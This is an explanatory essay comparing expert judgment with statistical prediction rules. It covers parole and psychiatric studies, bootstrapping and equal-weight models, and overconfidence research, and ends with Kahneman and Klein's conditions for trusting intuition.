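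In a 1982 study of parole in Pennsylvania by Carroll and colleagues, interviewers who had met each prisoner and had his background file rated his prospects. Within a year of release, about a quarter of the parolees had failed by committing a crime, absconding or breaking the terms of their parole. According to Dawes and colleagues, none of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of these outcomes, and the largest correlation was 0.06. A formula using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22.

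The formula's result is weak, but earlier formulas that relied mainly on prior record had reached about 0.30. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the interviewers. The board refused parole in about 15% of cases, almost always on the interviewers' recommendation, so many of the men they thought most dangerous were not released and could not fail on parole. Their ratings did carry some information about violence. Among parolees convicted of new offences, ratings of assaultive potential correlated 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, although past heroin use alone correlated 0.45. If the interviews had revealed much about which of the released men would fail, an average score would have shown it.

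Averages matter even to someone who faces a decision only once, like the prisoner choosing between two revolvers. Recht's stronger objection concerns what goes into the average. He writes that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that an actuarial evaluation leaves out. The score can weight some mistakes more heavily than others, but it can't include a benefit that nobody recorded. Recht also warns that practitioners who constantly defer to automated rules may lose their expertise or grow complacent. Complacency matters even for accuracy, since someone has to stay alert enough to notice the broken legs. These objections don't show that experts predict better than rules, but they are a good reason not to assume that the more accurate forecast always leads to the better decision.

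### Few outcomes, recordable facts and many cases

The grouping argument applies only when someone can list the possible outcomes, record the relevant facts and find enough similar cases to count. Meehl's early evidence came from questions of this kind. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* records that researchers in all but one of the studies in his 1954 book were predicting success in training or schooling, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis. Meehl thought it was too early for a sweeping generalisation.

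The range of recordable facts has grown since then. Recht notes that in 1986 Meehl still thought computers could barely recognise printed characters, whereas language models can now process detailed health records. A rule can now use a psychiatrist's written description of a patient, which once needed a human reader.

But using more facts leaves fewer cases in each group. Grove and Meehl calculate that ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 groups. If Burgess had divided his 3,000 parolees this way, he would have had about three men per group. A table that repeats the rate among three past cases can forecast only 0, a third, two thirds or 1. If the true rate is 30%, its Brier score will average 0.21 + 0.21/3 = 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 of the judge who wavers for no reason. With 100 past cases in the group, the average would be 0.212, close to the 0.21 expected from forecasting the true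 rate.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest group that still has enough cases for a stable rate. Grove and Meehl reply that stability is a matter of degree, so this advice doesn't settle how narrow the group should be. A regression equation avoids some of this difficulty by giving each fact one weight, whatever the other facts are. With ten yes-or-no facts, this means estimating about ten weights instead of 1,024 rates, but the equation misses any case in which two facts mean something different together than they do apart. Real files also have gaps, and Recht considers the available methods for handling missing data poor.

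The argument implies only that an expert with the same facts can't, on average, predict better than a rule based on the true group rates. A particular rule may still do poorly, and an expert may easily beat one whose builder had too few cases to estimate those rates.

### When the future stops resembling the past

A rate from old cases is useful only while it stays roughly true. Suppose that reoffending in the example group falls from 30% to 10%, but the parole board keeps using 0.3. Its Brier score will be 0.13, while a forecaster who has noticed the change will score 0.09. The board may not notice the problem, because 0.13 is better than its previous score of 0.21. Rare outcomes are easier to forecast, so the board's score can improve even though its rate is out of date.

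Statistical rules can lose accuracy over time. The Illinois parole table overestimated violations within a few years, and the Swedish FoVOx tool was less accurate for newer patients. Recht cites further studies, including one of AI models by Vela and colleagues (2022), and concludes that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy and take massive effort to keep up to date. Technology companies call the problem staleness and constantly retrain their systems. In medicine, he writes, risk assessments may stay unchanged for decades although they become ineffective within years. He supports that claim with a study by García and colleagues (2014), but it measured how long clinical guideline recommendations remain valid, so it is only indirect evidence about the accuracy of risk scores.

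Experts' experience can go out of date too. Grove and Meehl point out that clinics change staff, and that new staff have trained elsewhere under supervisors with other theories. The "subjective equation" in a clinician's head may therefore transfer to a new group of patients no better than a written one. They also argue that a rule can lose some accuracy in a new setting and still be the better choice. If it was 20% more accurate than clinicians in several earlier studies, a loss of 10% would leave it ahead.

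That reasoning works for a rule that has beaten clinicians by a wide margin in a similar setting, but many rules do only slightly better than clinicians or no better. Grove and Meehl's suggestion is more useful. A clinic can have a trainee or clerk tally the rule's hits and misses, and after a few hundred cases it will know whether the rule still works there. The clinic could tally the clinicians' hits and misses too.

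Meehl's comparison gives the rule the same information as the expert, so the rule should account for any change people can foresee. A parole board that knows a new drug treatment programme has opened, for example, should adjust the table before comparing it with anyone's judgment. Somebody has to decide how large the adjustment should be, often before any outcomes are available, so the adjusted rule depends partly on expert judgment.

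A decision can also change how likely the predicted outcome is. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) endorses a criticism that the legal scholar Sonja Starr made of risk scores in sentencing. A score estimates how likely someone is to reoffend under current conditions, but a judge choosing between prison and probation needs to know how that risk would differ between the two sentences. Two offenders with the same score may respond very differently to prison, and a table of past reoffending rates doesn't show which of them prison would help.

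When new cases have outcomes completely different from anything in the past, neither the clinician nor the actuary can predict them, as Recht remarks. Neither the expert's experience nor the actuary's table covers such cases. Few cases are that new. A surgeon who meets an unknown condition has probably operated on something similar, and may do better than chance by working from the resemblance. But the grouping argument takes the groups as given, so it provides no way to decide which earlier patients count as similar.

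## Rules that need no record of outcomes

A table of past rates is no help when nobody has recorded outcomes. Dawes gave the example of a graduate school that wants students who will achieve "professional self-actualization". Nobody has a precise measure of this, and even with one, the school would have to wait at least 20 years after its students finished their doctorates to apply it. Dawes asked whether the admissions committee must then rely on unaided intuition.

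An organization with no record of outcomes can still build a prediction rule in at least three ways. It can fit a formula to its own past judgments and use the formula to score new applicants, which is called a model of the judge. It can put the cues on a common scale and add them up without fitted weights, which is called an equal-weight rule. Or it can ask experts how they make their decisions and turn their answers into explicit rules.

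People can build these rules without data on outcomes. But the evidence that the rules work comes almost entirely from tasks with known outcomes, because researchers needed those outcomes to score them.

### The lens model equation

It seems odd that a copy of an expert could predict better than the expert. The usual explanation comes from the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which a judge can't observe an outcome directly and sees it only through cues, as if through a lens. Kenneth Hammond and colleagues turned the model into an equation in 1964. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used this version of it:

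r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the best-fitting weighted sum of the cues.
- Rₛ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum of the cues that fits those judgments best.
- G is the match between the two weighted sums, the correlation between their predictions. It is 1 if the judge gives the cues the same relative weights as the best formula would.
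- C is the judge's valid insight beyond a weighted sum, the correlation between the parts of the judgments and of the outcomes that the two sums leave unexplained.

Suppose the outcome's predictability is 0.6, the match is 0.8, the judge's consistency is 0.7 and C is zero. The judge's accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.34. A formula fitted only to the judge's judgments always treats the same cues in the same way, so its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The whole gain comes from removing the judge's inconsistency.

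The formula also leaves out any of the judge's insight that a weighted sum can't express. In this example, the second half of the equation is about 0.57 × C, and the formula gained 0.14 from consistency, so the judge would need a C above 0.25 to do better than the formula. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cite earlier research in which C averaged only 0.08.

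"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for Rₛ. A judge who always applies the same complicated pattern will also have a low Rₛ, because a weighted sum can't reproduce the pattern. If the pattern is valid, C will be positive.

A model of the judge also can't correct the judge's mistakes in weighting the cues. If the judge gives most weight to a useless cue, the formula will do the same in every case.

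### Do models of experts beat the experts?

Goldberg tested this with patient profiles from his 1965 study of psychiatric diagnosis. Each profile consisted of 11 test scores, and 29 clinical psychologists had each rated all 861 patients from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a model by fitting weights for the 11 scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then compared the ratings and the models' predictions with the diagnoses, which were either psychosis or neurosis.

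The average psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average model's predictions correlated 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 models did better than the psychologists they modeled, and no psychologist beat their own model by more than about 0.01.

The equation shows why the gain was so small. The psychologists' average consistency was 0.77, so raising it to 1 added about 0.07 to accuracy. Their average C was 0.08, and losing that insight reduced accuracy by nearly 0.05. The psychologists did see something in the profiles that a weighted sum missed, but it improved their accuracy less than their inconsistency reduced it.

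A model of an expert is only useful if it also works on cases the expert hasn't judged. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 72% of the models were still more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. In the group of 200 patients whom the psychologists had judged most accurately, all 29 models were more accurate. Models built from just 33 of these patients, very few for setting 11 weights, were still more accurate on the others 62% of the time.

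Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, higher than the typical model, while a model of the averaged ratings reached only 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled much of the psychologists' inconsistency, so the model had less to remove, but it lost the insight they shared. Pooling judgments may therefore be better than modelling them if enough experts are available. But every expert then has to judge every case, whereas a model frees them for other work.

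However, the overall advantage of 0.03 may be partly an artefact. If some hospitals used the test scores to make their diagnoses, a weighted sum of the scores would probably predict those diagnoses unusually well. Goldberg marks three of his seven groups of patients as "uncontaminated", which presumably means that the hospitals diagnosed them without using the scores. In those groups the average model's advantage was 0.02, 0.10 and −0.07, and the negative result came from the largest of the three.

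Other researchers soon repeated the comparison. According to Dawes, Wiggins and Kohen asked psychology students at the University of Illinois to predict other students' grades from ten facts about each, and every judge's model was more accurate than the judge. Libby found an apparent exception in 1976, when he asked 43 bank loan officers to pick which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of the officers classified 72% correctly. Goldberg pointed out that many of the officers' financial ratios were highly skewed, with a few extreme values. After he rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models were more accurate than their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, though Dawes seems to have chosen it after seeing the results.

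*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 judgment tasks, such as estimating the probability of heart disease and forecasting share prices. It excluded studies in which judges received feedback on their accuracy. On average, the models' correlations with the outcomes were 0.07 higher than the judges' (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The difference was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so the models may have been no more accurate than the experts.

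Kaufmann and Wittmann write that the models were more accurate in 42 of the 52 tasks, but their list of results shows the model ahead in 35, level to two decimal places in six and behind in 11. In four weather-forecasting tasks, the models were no more accurate than the forecasters, as the equation predicts when forecasters are already very consistent. In a 1963 study of estimating people's IQ from inkblot tests, clinicians and students both beat models of themselves by 0.14 to 0.19.

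Kaufmann and Wittmann also estimated the gain after correcting for measurement error and similar problems, which raised it from 0.07 to 0.23. The larger figure is the estimated gain if researchers could measure judgments and outcomes perfectly, so nobody using a model in practice should expect it. The correction also reversed the order of the two groups, making the gain larger for experts (0.22) than for novices (0.17), so it is unclear whether experts benefit less than novices.

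### Equal and random weights

When a model of a judge predicts better than the judge, this shows that consistency helps, but not that the judge's weights are good. In 1974, Dawes and Corrigan tested the judges' weights by replacing them with random ones. They put the cues on a common scale and decided in advance whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction. They then drew the size of each weight at random and repeated this 10,000 times for each task.

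They also tried equal weights. Equal weighting needs cues on a common scale, because a test score between 500 and 800 would otherwise outweigh a grade average between 3 and 4. The usual method is to express each cue as its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations.

Dawes reports these correlations with the true outcomes. The last column gives the accuracy on new cases of weights fitted to outcomes.

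| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
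| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The random rules did about as well as the models of the judges overall, and better in all three tasks about students. So the judges' weights contained little useful expertise beyond the direction of each cue. Equal weights did better than both kinds of rule in every task.

Weights fitted to outcomes were clearly better than equal weights only in the diagnosis task, which had 861 patients. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per cue to beat equal weights on new cases. The Illinois data had 90 students and ten cues, or nine students per cue, and equal weights did slightly better.

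The table provides weaker evidence than it seems to. The two Illinois rows use the same 90 students, so they are not independent tests of equal weights. The correlation of 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee is based on only 23 students, because the committee changed its rating scale from year to year, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6.

A dean told Dawes that the formula's correlation of about 0.4 was no more useful than the committee's 0.2, because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation in students' later ratings is better than explaining 4%. He also saw no reason to assume that any method could predict the other 84%, since so much in a career depends on chance.

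Yu and Kuncel (2020) found a similar result for hiring in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, where they compared experts' judgments with several weighting schemes in three datasets (total sample 847). Random weights reliably did better than the experts if the same weights were used for every candidate. In two of the datasets, the experts were no more accurate than would be expected from random weights that changed from candidate to candidate. Yu and Kuncel conclude that employers should either use systems that control consistency or average the judgments of several experts.

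An equal-weight rule can be very crude. When a doctor asked Dawes whether he could predict how well the doctor and his wife got along, Dawes proposed the rate at which a couple had sex minus the rate at which they argued. A colleague already had data on 42 couples in which one partner had counted both. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, but only two of the 30 happy couples did, so the rule would have classified 40 of the 42 correctly.

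In two later groups, the difference correlated with how happy people said they were, at 0.40 for 27 people in Oregon and 0.81 for 28 couples in Texas. The Texas couples rated their happiness after keeping count, which may have influenced their answers, and one of them decided to divorce after seeing the totals.

### Why the weights matter so little

Two rules can differ in which cue they weight more and still put people in mostly the same order. For example, one rule might give cue Y twice as much weight as cue X, while another does the reverse, with both cues on a common scale. If the correlation between the cues is c, the correlation between the two rules is (4 + 5c)/(5 + 4c), which is 0.80 if the cues are unrelated and 0.93 if c is 0.5. The orders are similar because a high score on either cue raises a person's total under both rules. They are more similar when the cues are positively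 correlated, since someone who scores high on one then tends to score high on the other.

The same thing happens with accuracy. Suppose the first cue correlates at 0.4 with the outcome, the second correlates at 0.2, and the two cues correlate at 0.3 with each other.

| Rule | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|
| Best possible weights | 0.41 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 |
| Equal weights, second cue in the wrong direction | 0.17 |

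The best rule gives the first cue more than four times as much weight as the second, yet equal weights reduce accuracy by only 0.04. Researchers call this a flat maximum because accuracy barely falls as the weights move away from the best ones. Chance errors in weights fitted to a small sample could easily reduce accuracy by more than 0.04. Getting a cue's direction wrong does far more harm than weighting the cues equally, even if it is the weaker cue.

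Equal weights beat random weights in the table because the average of many random rules is close to an equal-weight rule. Each random rule overweights some cues and underweights others, and these errors cancel out in the average, so the average correlates more highly with the outcome than the typical random rule does. Clinicians' pooled judgments are more accurate than the typical clinician's for much the same reason.

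Weights matter more when cues are negatively correlated. If c is −0.5, the two rules correlate only 0.50. Grades and test scores can be negatively correlated among students a university has already admitted, because it may accept low scores from applicants with excellent grades and vice versa.

Adding up cues can work even when the true relationship isn't a simple sum. In the ellipse task, experimenters calculated each ellipse's value with a formula that multiplied its size, shape and greyness together in pairs. The equal-weight sum still correlated 0.97 with the true value. Adding works if a higher value of each cue always predicts a higher outcome, whatever the other cues are. Body temperature doesn't meet that condition as a sign of health, because both high and low readings are bad. Someone who knows this has to recode it first, perhaps as the distance from normal.

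### Combining hunches and writing rules down

The cues can be experts' own observations as well as test scores. Dawes describes a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. All the patients later died, and the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long they lived, but a regression equation using the coded features did predict survival time.

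That equation used weights fitted to the survival times, so it needed outcomes. Kaufmann and Wittmann list what appear to be the same 193 cases and report that models of the pathologists did no better than the pathologists themselves. The pathologists had seen features that mattered but did not combine them in a way that predicted survival, and applying their method more consistently couldn't fix that.

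Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, tested whether a rule could be built from clinicians' hunches. In their first study, they built prediction models only from clinicians' speculations, and these performed well compared with regression models. In the second, judges made a series of smaller judgments as well as an overall prediction. A mechanical combination of the smaller judgments was more accurate than the overall predictions, although the judges had no say in how to combine them. Dana and Thomas conclude that clinicians provide information that a table of frequencies can't capture, but that the final decision should follow a fixed rule.

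Experts can also write down how they reason from one fact to another. An early example is MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics. Specialists in infectious disease helped write hundreds of if-then rules for it. In a typical rule, if a bacterium had a certain appearance and the patient had a certain history, this counted as evidence of a given strength that the bacterium belonged to a particular species.

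In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN on a small number of meningitis cases. Outside specialists assessed treatment plans from MYCIN and from Stanford doctors without knowing which were which, so prejudice for or against computers couldn't affect their verdicts. They found MYCIN's plans acceptable at least as often as those of the Stanford specialists. But the test measured whether other experts approved of the plans, not whether patients who followed them recovered.

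Experts who write rules may also misjudge how strong each piece of evidence is. Lehner and Sadigh (2013), in *Reasoning under Uncertainty*, used a computer to simulate the effect of such errors. They generated thousands of problems in which a hypothesis was either true or false, added random errors to the probabilities an expert would supply, and compared ways of combining the evidence. One was Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, which multiplies the strengths of the pieces of evidence. Another simply counted the points for and against.

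With seven pieces of evidence and errors of up to 0.6 in each probability, Bayes' rule gave a true hypothesis a probability below 11% in about 16% of cases. The simple count made this kind of mistake in only about 0.2% of cases. But the count strongly supported a true hypothesis in only 1% of cases, compared with 40% for Bayes' rule, and usually gave a result somewhere in the middle. A count is therefore safer when experts' numbers are unreliable, but it is often inconclusive.

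In the simulation, going from four pieces of evidence to seven hardly improved a count that treated each piece as separate, even with no errors in the probabilities. The extra evidence helped considerably when the count allowed for how the pieces depended on one another. For example, if a fever and a high pulse both come from the same infection, they shouldn't count as two independent signs of it. The problems were randomly generated, so results with real evidence may be better or worse.

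A recent version of the approach uses AI models to apply the experts' rules. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Forum AI for evaluating AI systems' answers. Senior experts assess specific answers and explain their reasoning, and the team turns the explanations into written standards. Other experts apply the standards to more answers, and the team rewrites any standard that they keep disagreeing about. The team then adjusts an AI model until it reproduces the experts' judgments as closely as possible.

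Goldfarb and colleagues tested the method on judging whether AI answers about the news were neutral. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI model's F1 score against the experts' consensus was 0.86. F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses, and its maximum is 1.

This is good evidence that the model can copy these experts, although it comes from the organisation that built it. As with MYCIN, the standard of success was expert opinion. If the experts share a mistaken idea of neutral reporting, the model will apply it to every answer it evaluates.

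### What these rules still need

Someone has to choose the right cues, and Dawes thought that experts were good at choosing them but bad at adding them up. In 1974, for example, the Denver police wanted to replace their ammunition with a hollow-point bullet that would more reliably stop a suspect from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the new bullets would cause worse injuries. Both sides found ballistics experts to support them.

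Hammond and Adelman separated what a bullet should do from what each bullet does. The policymakers named three effects that mattered: stopping a suspect from returning fire, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these effects without deciding which bullet was best. The policymakers couldn't agree on how important each effect was, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three effects and less likely to injure than the one the police had wanted. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

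Settling the dispute required no record of shootings, but nobody checked whether the bullet performed as the experts predicted. The choice of weights also had limited influence. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were clearly inferior to some other bullet, so any sensible weighting would have led to one of those eight.

The rule also needs the right direction for each cue. The direction is usually easy to judge for earlier convictions and much harder for a prisoner's apparent remorse. Dawes and Corrigan's random rules did well partly because the researchers had set every direction correctly before drawing the weights. Without a record of outcomes, a builder who gets a direction wrong may never find out.

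The relation between the cues and the outcome must also hold steady. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, show mathematically when a simple weighted sum will predict more accurately in a new setting than a more elaborate rule. Suppose one hospital's data contain a weighted-sum relationship and a more complicated pattern, such as a risk that jumps when two symptoms occur together. In a new hospital, the weighted-sum relationship is the same but the other pattern is weaker. If that pattern keeps less than half its original strength, a rule that leaves it out will make smaller errors on average than one that includes it in full.

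This gives some reason to prefer simple rules when conditions are likely to change. It also suggests that a model of a judge may lose little in a new setting by leaving out the judge's more complicated insights, if those depended on local conditions. But Lin and colleagues assume that the weighted-sum part doesn't change. If a cue that used to signal danger becomes harmless, or begins to signal safety, an equal-weight rule will fail as well. They also prove their result for an idealised case rather than testing it on real data.

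Even a rule that meets all these conditions gives only a ranking. Critics complained that Dawes had measured success by correlation, which ignores the costs of different mistakes. He answered that most social decisions involve choosing the best from a set of options, such as the best 20 applicants, which requires only a good ranking. But a ranking isn't enough to decide whether a single case is safe enough. An equal-weight score can rank 100 prisoners by risk, but a parole board that wants to release everyone with less than a 10% risk of reoffending can't tell from the score where on the list to stop.

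## Confidence, experience and feedback

Unlike an equal-weight score, an expert can give a numerical estimate of the risk in a single case and say how confident they are in it. Whether that confidence is informative depends on the kind of work the expert does and on what they have been able to learn from past mistakes.

### More facts, more confidence

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published an experiment on how confidence changes as a judge learns more about a case. According to Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Oskamp recruited eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates. They read about "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old war veteran who had been a troubled adolescent. The case came in four parts, covering his present job, his childhood, his school and college years, and his time in the army and afterwards. After each part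 the judges answered the same multiple-choice questions about Kidd and estimated the chance that each of their answers was right. Each question had five options, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

After the first part, the judges got 26% of the answers right, and their average confidence was 33%. Their confidence rose as they read on, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. By the end, more than 90% were overconfident. The psychologists' ratings did not differ significantly from the students'.

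This was a single case, and Kidd may have been unusually hard to read. People may also feel surer after answering the same questions four times simply because they have committed themselves to their answers. But the result fits the studies in which counsellors and interviewers had far more information than a formula and predicted no better.

### The illusion of validity

Daniel Kahneman, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on judgment, assessed candidates for officer training as a psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He used field tests, other observations and an interview. In one exercise, according to the Davidson Institute's *Daniel Kahneman*, two psychologists watched a group attempt a difficult task and tried to work out who could lead and who was merely boastful. Monthly feedback from staff at the officer school showed that the psychologists' assessments had predicted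 almost nothing.

Kahneman described this experience in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 article he wrote with Gary Klein, a psychologist known for admiring experts, while Kahneman doubted them. They report that the bad news did not weaken Kahneman's conviction that he understood each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity, the unjustified confidence that often comes with clinical judgment.

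The school could presumably report only on admitted candidates, so selective labels may have made the assessments look somewhat less accurate than they were. That doesn't explain why the assessors stayed so confident after seeing the results.

Kahneman and Klein argue that people feel confident when their information fits together, whether or not it is any good. Suppose an assessor notes that a candidate spoke loudly, took charge and gave orders. The three notes form a convincing picture because they agree, but they all describe the same few minutes of behaviour, so together they provide little more information than one would alone.

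### Are surer judgments more often right?

An overconfident expert can still be worth listening to. Plous imagines someone who is right 50% of the time when 70% confident, 60% when 80% confident and 70% when 90% confident. The confidence levels are all 20 points too high, but anyone who knew this could subtract 20 points and have a good forecast.

Clinicians' confidence is only weakly related to their accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24). Suppose clinicians are right 60% of the time overall and feel sure about half of their judgments. With a correlation of 0.15, they would be right about 67% of the time when sure and 53% when unsure.

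Miller and colleagues describe the link between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy as stronger than earlier writers had assumed. They also found signs that journals had favoured small studies with weak or negative results, so the true link may be a little stronger than the one they measured. The link was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgments, as Oskamp's judges did.

Extreme confidence is especially unreliable. In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common in the United States, and what the odds were that they were right. People were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 85–90% of the time when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1. In a later version, 13 of 19 people agreed to bet money at odds based on their answers, so they seem to have believed the odds they gave.

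These were ordinary people answering general-knowledge questions, which Plous notes tend to produce a lot of overconfidence. But engineering organisations have made similarly confident estimates. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded on the programme's 25th mission, NASA's official estimate was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. If that had been correct, the chance of a disaster within 25 launches would have been about 1 in 4,000. Plous allows that NASA may have needed to appear confident, so the estimate may not have reflected what its engineers believed.

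### What experience adds

Clinicians' experience is only weakly associated with the accuracy of their judgments. In 2009, Paul Spengler, Ægisdóttir and colleagues combined 75 studies of this relationship, covering 4,607 clinicians. They counted both education and clinical work as experience. More experienced clinicians were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, and the effect stayed small in every kind of comparison the team tested.

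They describe this as a gain in accuracy of almost 13%, which makes it sound larger than it is. If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen experienced clinician will be more accurate than a randomly chosen less experienced one about 53% of the time. Grove and colleagues found no reliable benefit from experience in their 136 studies, but they could easily have missed an effect this small.

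Clinicians may learn from experience even if the average gain is small. If most of the learning happens early, a comparison between people who have all had some training will miss it. Clinicians can also work for decades without finding out which of their judgments were wrong. Kahneman and Klein point out that psychotherapists get plenty of feedback on short-term matters, such as how a patient responds within a session, but feedback on their long-term failures is late, sparse and ambiguous.

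### Weather forecasters and doctors

American weather forecasters have given probabilities of rain for decades, and those probabilities are very good. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed results from routine and experimental forecasts and concluded that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. Plous reproduces a later graph by the same researchers that compares the stated chance of rain with how often it rained, and the two are almost identical.

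The same graph shows doctors who were much too sure that their patients had pneumonia. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009, a reprint of a 1981 study) reports that doctors at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but responded sensibly to differences in how well symptoms predicted it and appeared to use the base rate correctly.

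Some of this overestimation may come from caution rather than from misjudging the probability. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, and a doctor who has that in mind may state a higher probability than the evidence supports.

The doctors were also learning from incomplete results. Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, found that doctors relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not order them for every patient who had it. The doctors came to favour the signs that were associated with pneumonia among the patients they X-rayed, which predicted the disease less accurately than the signs associated with it among all patients.

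A doctor might order X-rays only for patients with crackling sounds in the chest. If twenty of the doctor's patients have pneumonia but only ten of them have crackles, the X-rays confirm those ten cases, and the other ten patients go home with another diagnosis. Every case the doctor knows about had crackles, so the doctor becomes more confident that pneumonia without crackles is rare. This is the selective labels problem again, but here it distorts the expert's own learning as well as the data.

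Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because they see the next day's weather whatever they predicted, and their forecast can't change it. According to Plous, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also get regular feedback and show little or no overconfidence.

The comparison between the two professions is still loose. Forecasters could consult statistical forecasts, so their probabilities did not come from unaided judgment. Skill can also vary between tasks within a profession. Kahneman and Klein cite research showing that weather forecasters predict temperature and rain more successfully than hail.

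### Fire commanders and nurses

The best case for expert intuition comes from kinds of experts that Meehl's followers rarely studied. In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues investigated how commanders of firefighting companies made decisions under time pressure. The commanders usually thought of only one option, which was usually adequate, although the researchers had expected them to compare two.

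A commander would recognise the kind of fire from experience, think of a plausible response and imagine carrying it out in that building. If the plan seemed to work, the commander gave the order. If it had a flaw, the commander tried to fix it, and moved on to another option only if that failed. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. It depended on patterns that commanders had learned over more than ten years, which helped them anticipate how flames would spread or notice that a house was about to collapse.

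The idea came from research on chess, where masters often see the best move at once and weaker players may never consider it. William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", so an expert's hunch need not be mysterious, even when the expert can't explain it.

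Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. The researchers asked them in detail about particular babies and drew up a list of signs from their answers. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and Crandall and a colleague turned them into a training course.

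This is good evidence that the nurses had noticed something real, but weaker evidence of how accurate they were. In interviews about memorable cases, nurses describe the babies they were right to worry about, so researchers learn little about how many healthy babies also worried them. Researchers in Klein's field also usually identify experts by asking their colleagues. If firefighters say that a blaze would have spread less under another captain, that captain counts as an expert. Colleagues can probably tell a good captain from a poor one, but their opinion doesn't show whether a rule would do better than both.

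Kahneman and Klein see this difference in standards as one reason their two camps seemed to disagree. An experienced clinician can be better than a novice and worse than a formula. Once researchers have written down the signs the nurses look for, those signs could also go into a formula, and Dawes would have expected the formula to combine them better than the nurses do.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

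Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to establish where they disagreed, and found that they mostly didn't. They concluded that an intuitive judgment is likely to be skilled only if two conditions hold:

- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next.
- The person has had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

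The regularity can be statistical. A good poker player loses many hands, but better bets still pay off over time, so players can learn to make them. The conditions also don't guarantee skill, since some people have more talent than others.

A fire commander judging whether a building will collapse meets both conditions. A weakening building very probably gives off physical signs, and a commander who has attended many fires has seen what followed them, often within minutes. But this skill has limits, as in Kahneman and Klein's example of a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding around the structural supports has been unexpectedly damaged. Firefighters have had no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

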